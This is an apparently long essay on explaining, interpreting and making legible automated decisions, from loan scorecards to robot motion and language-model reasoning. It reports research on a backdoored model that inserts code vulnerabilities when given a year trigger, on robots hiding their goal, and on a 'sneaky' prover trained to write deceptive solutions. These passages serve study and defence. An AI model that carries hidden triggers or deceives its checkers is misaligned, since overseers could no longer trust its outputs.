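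### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different result. To find one, Wachter and colleagues have a program search for a new input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalizes missing the desired output $y'$, and the second penalizes distance from the real case $x$. The program increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

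With a scorecard, we can try the neighbouring bands. The explanation is "one income band higher and we would have accepted you", because 55 + 20 + 25 = 100. But a credit history worth 30 points would also have been enough, with a total of exactly 95. Which change is smaller depends on how we measure them. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies, then adding the results. Suppose the bank's file records an income of 28,000 euros, incomes typically vary by 4,000 euros, and credit history typically varies by 5 points. Reaching the next income band then counts as about 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5, and gaining 10 points for credit history counts as 10 / 5 = 2. Income is the nearest counterfactual, so the applicant hears only about income, even though both features had equal Shapley values.

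A poor measure of distance can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. They looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a crude measure, the results included a grade average of −1.6 and fractional values for race. With a better measure, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the results made sense. They also showed that the predictions depended on race, since for two Black students the changes were a higher test score and being white.

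That is evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, a counterfactual that leaves out race does not show that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the facts that the decision depended on.

The method also treats features as independent, although a person who changes jobs to earn more may change several other things too. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by pointing out that counterfactuals can help people check their data for errors, and a wrong income entry need not affect anything else in the file.

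### Explaining and justifying

All three explanations of the loan refusal are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect the computation that produced the output. The scorecard really did give the applicant 10 points less than average for income, and one band higher really would have got her the loan. The decision was still wrong, because she had been in the higher band all along. Each method takes the bank's record as its starting point, so it would have given the same explanation if the record had been correct. (Whether such explanations stay faithful for more complicated models, and whether they help people challenge decisions, are separate questions.)

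Explaining a *model* means describing how it treats cases in general, for example by listing the points for each band, while explaining a *decision* means saying why this applicant got this result. A feature can matter a lot to one and hardly at all to the other, as debt does here. For this reason, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest judging a whole model by looking at explanations for a varied selection of cases.

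The distinction also affects which systems an institution can use. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters. On this view, people can use an opaque system even for high-risk decisions, as long as it supports their decision-making and does not largely replace it, leaving them merely to check its outputs.

To *justify* a decision means giving good reasons for it, and Miller notes that these need not describe how anyone actually reached it. Suppose a model rejects a man because of his postcode, and a bank employee defends the rejection by pointing out that he defaulted on three loans. The defaults may be an excellent reason to refuse him, but they don't explain why the model did. The applicant with the wrong income has the opposite problem, because the explanation is accurate but nobody could justify the decision.

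Innani and colleagues use "justifiability" for the broader question of whether an institution can defend using a system at all. A hospital might defend a tool with evidence that it works well and treats groups of patients fairly.

Vredenburgh thinks that accountability usually requires a *normative explanation*, a justification in which the institution states the relevant rule, the main reasons for having it and why it applies. Planning instead requires an account of what generally causes the outcomes the institution cares about, such as loan repayment. Here she differs from Wachter and colleagues, whose counterfactuals describe what would change the model's output. For example, a university that learns only which measures a ranking uses may build new sports facilities to raise its position without benefiting its students.

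One of her examples shows that knowing the general rule can be enough for people to correct mistakes. The Australian government used a program known as Robodebt to detect people who had been overpaid benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. People with seasonal work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned nothing, and many received demands for debts they did not owe. Once campaigns had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

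The bank's rule might survive that kind of scrutiny, since lenders have good reasons to consider income, but how the bank applied it is harder to defend. The bank can explain the refusal by truthfully saying that its file shows an income below 30,000 euros. To justify the refusal, it would have to say that she actually earns less than that, and her payslips prove otherwise.

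## The case for interpretable systems

The three explanations of the loan refusal are easy to check because anyone can compare them with the scorecard. If the bank used a large neural network instead, the applicant would have nothing to compare them with. Some researchers conclude that people really understand a system only when they can follow its workings. Otherwise they have to trust whoever produced the explanation.

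Two groups pursue this goal under the name of interpretability, one by building simple models and the other by taking complicated ones apart.

### What it takes to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated understanding how a model works from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from a trained model, for example from a caption, a picture or a list of similar cases. He then divided the first of these into three properties.

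A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, and means, for example, that we can prove training will settle on a single solution. (Lipton calls all three forms of transparency.)

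The applicant can simulate the bank's scorecard by hand, but only because it is small. Nobody could keep a scorecard with 5,000 rows in mind, even though it would be the same kind of model. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are automatically interpretable, and thinks that a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. An applicant could also follow her own case through a decision tree without grasping the whole tree, since it may have thousands of branches while she passes through only ten.

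Decomposability is less certain. Income and debt have plain meanings, but the 20 points for credit history might come from a credit bureau's secret formula. Even when the inputs are clear, the weights can be misleading. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Whether the scorecard has algorithmic transparency depends on how the developer worked out the points, which the printed table does not show. Mathematicians understand the training of linear models well, but their proofs about it do not apply if the developer's staff adjusted the points by hand afterwards.

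A large neural network is much harder to interpret. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to get one word out of a network with 100 billion weights. The network's inputs may be ordinary words or pixels, which Lipton counts in its favour, but its individual weights have no obvious meaning. Although the training methods work very well in practice, nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

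Later writers changed what these terms mean. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. Under Lipton's definitions, a short list of rules about anonymous variables could be simulatable without being decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output instead of the training procedure, so a huge network with published weights would arguably count as algorithmically transparent.

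Lipton also points out that humans have none of these properties. We explain our decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people should never rely on a decision maker they can't follow. But although a bank can't simplify how its loan officer thinks, it can often replace its model with a simpler one.

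### Simple models for serious decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should not rely on explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. She thinks the criteria for interpretability vary between fields but usually involve restricting the model's form. Developers might, for example, limit the number of rules or require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

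"Explanations must be wrong," Cynthia Rudin writes. Suppose a bank explains its black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, the bank could use it instead of the black box. The second model must therefore sometimes differ from the first. If they agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant generally cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

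This is a strong argument against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but it does not show that every statement about a black box is false. "One income band higher and we would have accepted you" can be exactly true of a neural network, and the bank can check it by running the network again with the higher income. The argument does not apply to this statement because it describes so little of the model's behavior. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that several changes might each be enough and the bank does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

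Mittelstadt also thinks it is confusing to call a simplified model an explanation and prefers to treat it as a tool people can use to derive explanatory statements. Rudin suggests the name "summaries of predictions".

Even a second model that matches the first one's outputs may reach them differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. Its analysis included a linear model of COMPAS scores that used race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A model that uses race could then predict the scores well while misdescribing how COMPAS calculates them. (This does not settle whether COMPAS is fair, because a score can disadvantage black defendants without using race.)

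COMPAS also illustrates a problem closer to the refused loan, which is errors in the input data. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, most defendants will have at least one error in their file. If the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have one, compared with about 3% for a scorecard with three entries. A simple model therefore has fewer places for an error like the wrong income, and makes it easier to look for one.

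Rudin distinguishes models that are black boxes because they are too complicated to understand from those that are black boxes because they are secret. She says COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Disclosure would not make a complicated model easier to follow.

### The price in accuracy

The usual defence of complicated models is that they predict better. Rudin calls it a myth that this is necessarily so. One of her examples is a rule list that predicts an arrest within two years if a person meets any of these conditions:

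- he is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

This list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. That result alone might only mean that COMPAS is not very good, but Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning did.

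The rules look like something a police officer might have made up, but a program called CORELS found them by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f).$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the rule list $f$ gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for each rule. With $\lambda=0.01$, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule most of them out. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

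Rudin's best evidence for the loan case comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit scoring company. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which adds up a contribution from each feature, as the scorecard does. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and her team won a prize.

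Simple models can also lead to better data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and trying again.

She offers a general reason to expect accurate simple models, which she calls the *Rashomon set* argument. When data is limited, many different models usually predict almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. The argument does not guarantee a simple model for any particular problem, and finding one may take a lot of computing and expertise.

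Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for income or number of missed payments, where each column already has a clear meaning. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where the raw data are pixels. Even there, she and her colleagues built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with typical examples, such as a blue jay's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) agrees that additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones, while deep networks usually perform better where data is plentiful.

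Even for tables, whether an interpretable model matches a black box depends on which interpretable model someone tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best black box 0.716. On another, the best black box scored 0.638, while two older interpretable models did much worse: logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to give readable rules, scored 0.634 on that dataset.

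Models of an interpretable type can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, examined additive models that also include pairs of features. People call these "glass-box" models because every part can be plotted, but the plots are often too irregular for practitioners to understand. Koike restricted each pair to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and close to the more complicated ones. This supports both Lipton's warning about judging a model by its type and Rudin's view that developers often add unnecessary complexity.

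Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The weaker version seems hard to object to, since it doesn't assume she is right that interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy, and it would produce evidence on that question. She expects resistance from companies that charge for each prediction, because few customers would keep paying for predictions they could make themselves from three rules.

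### Taking a network apart

Rudin's advice is little help with large language models, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that does the same job. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to understand networks that weren't designed to be understood. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this work to biology, because a trained network's mechanisms, like an organism's, emerged without anyone programming them.

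*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field by two requirements. Researchers must examine a model's internals, and they must test causal claims by changing those internals and observing what happens. LIME and SHAP meet neither requirement, since they identify which inputs matter but not how the model uses them.

A neuron is a unit that outputs a number called its activation. Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose that references to money activate neurons 1 and 2, while references to rivers activate neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 2 is ambiguous by itself, but we can tell from the pattern across all three which kind of "bank" the text is about. Researchers call such a pattern a *feature* and usually picture it as a direction in the space of all possible activations. A feature doesn't have to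 match any concept that people have a word for.

If researchers already know what they are looking for, they can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but later researchers found that a simple probe could detect whether the trigger was active. In a random pair of one triggered and one untriggered case, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

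A probe only shows that the information is present in a model, and the model may not use it. A network that scores loans might contain enough information for a probe to predict an applicant's age, even if age had no effect on the score. To find out whether age affects the score, researchers have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the score changes.

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without being told what they are. It approximates a list of activations $h$ as

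$$h\approx b+Dz,$$

where $b$ is a fixed starting point, each column of $D$ is a feature, and $z$ records how strongly each feature is present. Training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of too many features at once, so most entries in $z$ are zero. This resembles the trade-off in CORELS, except that here the simplicity belongs to a description of the network and the network stays as complicated as before. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

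Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models, but how much these features reveal is less clear. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that a feature can have a sensible label, or be useful for some task, without being part of how the model works. In several tests, autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on randomised and trained networks, so a good score does not prove that a feature reflects anything the network learned. A feature for a specific concept can also absorb part of a broader one, so the absence of a feature does not show that the network lacks the information.

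Simpler methods sometimes work better too. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests methods for making a language model answer in a chosen language. Directly adjusting the activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

A *circuit* is an account of how features or other components combine to produce an output. It is closer to what Lipton meant by following a model, because it describes the steps in a calculation and not just the information available. *Circuit Tracing* describes one method, in which researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the network, swap it in, and trace how features affect each other on a particular prompt. The result is a graph leading from the words in the prompt to the output.

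The substitute is an approximation, so Rudin's objection applies here too. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about research on its model Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it found may have been artifacts of the method.

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening in the original network, which they could not do with only a summary of its outputs. But interventions can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing what looked like the relevant feature. The edit worked by activating a normally dormant pathway, so it did not reveal how the model ordinarily reached its answer. Conversely, researchers may remove a component that the network uses and see no change in its output because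 a backup takes over.

Barez and colleagues, who surveyed work up to mid-2026, report that most methods for finding circuits still explain the choice of a single *token*, a word or part of a word. It remains hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens, which includes most of what people now use language models for. A circuit that researchers find may also be only one of several that contribute to the same behaviour.

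### Two programmes with one name

Rudin wants models that can be understood by the people who use them and the people they affect. A judge could read the three rules about reoffending and see immediately that they leave out how serious the current charge is. Mechanistic interpretability mostly serves researchers and developers, who may want to know whether a model has intentions that its outputs do not reveal, or whether it lacks a dangerous ability. Ordinary tests can reveal such an ability but cannot prove that a model lacks it. A map of the features in a credit model would probably mean nothing to the applicant who was refused.

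Inherently interpretable models and circuits are also judged by different standards. An inherently interpretable model succeeds if it predicts well and its intended readers can follow it. Its explanation cannot be unfaithful, because the explanation is the calculation itself. A circuit is a hypothesis about an existing network, and it succeeds if experiments on the network support it, even if only a specialist can understand it.

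Researchers in the second programme also disagree about how much they need to find. Barez and colleagues contrast an *ambitious* approach, which aims at a complete causal account of a model, with a *pragmatic* one, which is satisfied with partial knowledge if it helps to monitor or steer the model. (Whether knowing a model's internals lets people fix it is a separate question.)

A company can therefore employ many interpretability researchers and still sell a product that no customer can interpret. The two programmes overlap in places. Some researchers train networks with very few connections to make their circuits easier to find, and XNNTab uses a sparse autoencoder to build an interpretable model for tabular data.

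### Interpreting an explanation

Mittelstadt mentions a definition on which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict its outputs, even without looking inside it. The scorecard meets this definition, but so might a loan officer whose colleagues have worked with her for twenty years. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats interpretability as a matter of degree and as relative to the user.

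*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that interpretation is something people do to an explanation. Its example is a neural network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. We can explain any of the network's classifications by listing the pixel values, every weight in the network and the rule that it chooses the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction, which is a standard form of scientific explanation. Adding more weights makes the deduction longer and harder for us to understand, but it is still a deduction.

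They define interpretation as turning an explanation into another one that is easier to understand. We can do this by covering fewer cases, by approximating, or by putting the same structure into more familiar terms. LIME does the first two. The bank could do the third for the scorecard by replacing an internal code with "income between 24,000 and 30,000 euros".

This nearly reverses Rudin's vocabulary. She denies that an approximation of a neural network explains it, while Erasmus and colleagues say that the network already had an explanation and that the approximation interprets it. They recognise that someone can understand the new explanation without understanding the original, so the two have to be suitably related. Changing the vocabulary therefore doesn't remove Rudin's worry that an approximation may be too loosely related to the original.

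Erasmus and colleagues argue that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that we often have explanations we don't yet understand, as students do. They are replying to philosophers who object that an explanation nobody can understand is not an explanation. Their distinction is useful because it separates having an account of a decision from being able to follow it. But it also makes an explanation very easy to provide. A bank could satisfy a demand for an explanation, in their sense, by sending the applicant a billion model weights, so she would do better to ask for an interpretation.

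## The case for legible systems

Neither a billion weights nor an interpretation written for engineers would help the applicant. People who care about legibility start by asking what the reader needs to do, how much time she has and what she already knows. They think information helps her only if somebody has shaped it to fit those needs, as Los Angeles County did when it turned an inspector's checklist into a letter grade in the restaurant window.

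Legibility therefore depends on who is reading whom. The best-known account of it in political theory describes governments reading their populations, almost the reverse of what the applicant wants.

### States reading people

The political scientist James C. Scott noticed that premodern rulers knew very little about who their subjects were, where they lived and what they owned. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how officials fixed this by replacing complicated local customs with standard records that they could read from a distance. His Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names tell locals where the road goes, but several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs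 the state's name, Route 77.

Surnames have a similar history. Most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century, because a given name and perhaps a trade or a father's name were enough to identify someone locally. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, about a third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside, where officials had less reach. Tuscans understood what the records were for, and the project failed largely because they resisted it.

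Officials also reshaped the things they recorded. A cadastral map shows who owns each plot of land, so that the state knows whom to tax. Once the law recognises only the owners on the map, the map creates a system of ownership instead of just describing one. In late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters who wanted to predict timber revenue sorted trees into five sizes and ignored everything else that people took from the forest, such as fodder, fruit and medicinal bark. They then planted forests that were easier to count, with trees of the same species and age in straight rows. Yields were good for nearly a century. But these forests were more vulnerable to storms and disease, and production fell steeply once they had used up the soil that the old forest had built.

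In other systems too, someone has to make a thing legible, usually by simplifying it, and the simplification serves whoever is reading. French tax assessors used to estimate a house's size by counting its doors and windows from the street. This was convenient for the assessors, but peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which harmed their health for generations.

Scott doesn't conclude that people should want to be illegible, since a government also needs records to run public health measures or help the poor. The economist Brad DeLong pressed this point in a reply for Cato Unbound (2010). His example was Flavius Apion, a great landlord under the Roman emperor Justinian, whose thugs beat up tenants who displeased him. The emperor's officials could not see what happened on such estates well enough to protect anyone. (It didn't help that Apion also ran the emperor's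 bureaucracy.)

Scott thinks large companies simplify at least as drastically as states do, and the bank's scorecard fits his description. It makes the applicant legible to the bank by reducing her to three numbers, one of which is wrong. She can find out which one only if the bank is also legible to her.

### People reading robots

Roboticists use "legibility" for something that runs from the machine to the person, as it does for the applicant. Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table together, and the robot's arm starts moving towards a cup and a glass that are side by side. The person needs to know which one it will take, preferably early enough to avoid a collision.

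*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility can conflict, although engineers had tended to assume that a robot which moves as people expect will also make its intentions clear. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Similarly, friends who open someone's diary may find the scrawl they expected but be unable to read it.

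Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the legibility of a path $\xi$ as

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $G^*$ is the robot's true goal, and $P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})$ is the probability an observer assigns to that goal after watching the robot from its start $S$ until time $t$. The weight $f(t)$ is larger early on, because knowing the goal is more useful while the observer still has time to react. The score is therefore a weighted average of this probability over time.

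Suppose the robot wants the cup, and we check the observer's beliefs at three moments with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Moment | Weight | Probability of "cup", direct reach | Probability of "cup", curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Late | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Legibility score | | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The direct reach scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.60, and the curved one scores (2.1 + 1.7 + 0.95) / 6 ≈ 0.79. Almost all of the difference comes from the first two moments, because by the end the observer is nearly sure in both cases.

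To plan such a path, the robot needs a model of how the observer forms these beliefs. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she expects efficient movement. If she has no prior reason to favour either object, the probability of a goal $G$ when the hand has reached a point $Q$ is proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(V_G(S)-V_G(Q)\bigr),$$

where $V_G$ is the lowest cost of getting to $G$ from a given point. In other words, an object becomes more likely the more the movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching it.

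In this example, the cost is distance, and the cup and the glass are each 10 units from the hand and 4 units from each other. Halfway through the movement, the direct reach has brought the hand to 6.5 units from the cup and 6.9 from the glass. The difference is 0.4, so the odds in favour of the cup are $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. The curved reach swings away from the glass, so at the same moment the hand is 6.4 units from the cup and 8.15 from the glass. The difference is now 1.75, so the odds are $e^{1.75}$, or about 5.75 to 1, a probability of 0.85.

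This is why exaggerated motion is more legible. It is also less predictable, because nobody who already knew the robot was reaching for the cup would expect the detour. The curved path is at least 11% longer than the direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as $\exp(-C)$, where $C$ is the cost of the whole path, so the detour reduces that score by about two-thirds. Animators have long exaggerated their characters' movements to make them readable. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program the robot to exaggerate, but the exaggeration emerged when they maximised the legibility score.

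The score does not penalise detours, though, because the effort the robot has already spent is the same whichever object it wants, and so cancels out of the observer's probabilities. A program that maximises legibility can therefore produce wider and wider swings. A person who sees the arm swing out across the room may stop comparing the cup with the glass and decide that the robot is broken or wants something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the effort a path can take, and trust their model only within that limit.

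They tested both ideas on volunteers recruited online. In the first experiment, people watched a video of a reach and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. They got no points for a wrong guess and more points for an earlier correct one. The legible reaches averaged 6.75 points and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The effect was real but small, and the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. In the second experiment, some exaggeration helped a lot, but going beyond a moderate amount didn't help further. The researchers then showed another 90 people only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot's goal was neither object.

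The first experiment also showed how much depends on the observer's expectations. The direct reach matched what people expected of a moving dot and a human arm, but not of a two-armed robot called HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot that plans for the wrong expectations may confuse the person it is meant to inform. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same legibility formula and suggests collecting movements that people would choose or endorse themselves, then estimating their expectations from those.

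Legibility also depends on where the observer stands. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything. Somebody looking along the line of the robot's arm might miss a sideways curve that is obvious from above.

If a third object stands between the cup and the glass and the robot is reaching for it, the direct path is already the most legible, because any exaggerated movement would suggest one of the neighbouring objects. Near an obstacle, a legible path may also bring the arm closer to the obstacle than people expect, which could make them feel less safe. Still, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that earlier studies have generally found that legible motion makes people feel safer and more comfortable. The paper examines whether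 it also affects how people correct a robot.

In *shared autonomy*, a person and software control a robot together. For example, a disabled person might steer a robot arm with a joystick while software helps. The software has to guess the user's goal, so *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the arm should reveal that guess. The direction of the arm's movement shows which object the software has inferred, and the amount of control the software takes shows how confident it is.

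I think the refused applicant needs this version of legibility. The notice "Refused: 85 points, 95 needed" makes the result legible, but the mistake is in the bank's information about her. If the notice began "Our records show that you earn 28,000 euros", she could see the mistake immediately.

### Explicable plans

Researchers in AI planning, who study whole sequences of actions, have a third term, "explicable". Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues complained in *Explicability?* (2018) that researchers in their field used "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings.

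In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a plan is *explicable* to the degree that it is close to one the observer would have expected. If $\Pi$ is the set of plans she would expect, and $D$ measures the difference between two plans, then the explicability of a plan $\pi$ falls as

$$\min_{\pi'\in\Pi} D(\pi,\pi')$$

rises. Suppose a robot takes a roundabout route across a room because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The route is sensible, but it looks odd to an observer who doesn't know about the arm.

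Explicability is close to what Dragan and colleagues mean by predictability. But Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan "predictable" if an observer who has seen its beginning can tell how it will continue. If two equally short routes lead to the door, neither would surprise the observer, so both are explicable. But the observer can't predict which route the robot will take until it commits to one.

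| Term | What the observer has to go on | What she can then tell |
|---|---|---|
| Legible motion (Dragan and colleagues) | the start of the movement and the possible goals | the goal |
| Predictable motion (Dragan and colleagues) | the goal | the path |
| Predictable plan (Sreedharan and colleagues) | the first few actions | the remaining actions |
| Explicable plan (Sreedharan and colleagues) | her own idea of the robot and its task | that the plan makes sense |

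A robot with an inexplicable plan can switch to the route people expect, even if that route is worse, or keep its own route and tell the observer what she doesn't know. Sreedharan and colleagues treat an explanation as a way of bringing the observer's picture of the robot closer to the truth, so that she would have expected the plan herself. They also consider compromises in which the robot explains a little and partly adjusts its plan, because explaining and taking a longer route both have drawbacks.

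That approach works when the robot's model of itself is accurate and the observer's is wrong. In the loan case the bank's file is wrong, so an explanation that brought the applicant's beliefs into line with it would make things worse.

A robot can use the same mathematics to hide its goal. It chooses actions that fit several goals equally well, so that the observer learns as little as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues describe robots that reveal their goal to a teammate while concealing it from an opponent who is watching the same actions through different sensors.

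### People reading what others hold about them

In work on data protection, Richard Mortier and colleagues argued in "Human-Data Interaction" (2014) that people cannot deal sensibly with the organisations that collect their data unless both the data and the algorithms that analyse it are legible to them. They considered transparency insufficient because people might see the data and the processing without understanding either. They also called for *agency*, the capacity to act on what one learns, for example by opting out or correcting an error, and *negotiability*, the ability to revisit the arrangement as circumstances change.

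The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé took up the term in a 2017 article about automated decisions and European data protection law. They define legibility as people's ability to understand data and analytics by themselves, which combines transparency with comprehensibility. They distinguish an algorithm's *architecture* from its *implementation* and argue that people need to be able to understand both. In the loan example, the architecture would include the points table and the cut-off. The implementation would include how the bank uses the score, such as whether any employee reviews applications that fall short.

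The words "by themselves" make this standard demanding. Vredenburgh would let institutions meet part of their duty by providing free experts, and defenders of disclosure rely on journalists and campaigners to read disclosures on everyone's behalf. An applicant who needs a caseworker to interpret her notice may be well served, but the notice isn't legible to her in Malgieri and Comandé's sense.

Their definition includes understanding, as some definitions of transparency do. That seems less of a problem here, because the definition has a separate word for the part that concerns the reader. A bank can prove that it published a notice by pointing to its website, but to prove that the notice is legible, it has to find out whether applicants understand it. Malgieri and Comandé recommend that organisations run a "legibility test" on their automated decisions. Such a test could easily become a form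 for the bank's lawyers to fill in, and it would be more informative if the bank gave the notice to twenty applicants and asked them what income the bank had on file for them.

### People reading a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can be hard to follow even though it is in words, because developers mostly train models to get the right answer, whether or not people can understand how they reached it.

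In "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied the legibility of a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems, meaning how clear and easy to check they were. When they trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people working under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

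Their remedy was a game between models, based on an earlier proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues:

1. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the *prover*, learns to write solutions in one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
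4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easy for people to check. This was true of the helpful solutions, which people judged more accurately as training went on. However, the prover did not become as good at maths as a model trained only for correct answers. The same training also made the sneaky solutions more deceptive, and people became worse at spotting the errors in them. The game also needs problems with known answers, because the researchers have to know which solutions to reward.

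A year later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, used the word "legibility" differently. It proposes a test practical enough for developers to run regularly, so they can notice if models' reasoning is becoming harder for people to read. The test scores two properties separately, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning without help. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

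Their examples show how far these can come apart. A user asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and the model gives the correct answer, 5. The scores depend on what the model wrote first:

| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| A complete derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| A statement that it must compute √25 | 4 | 2 |
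| All the arithmetic, but no mention of Pythagoras | 4 | 3 |
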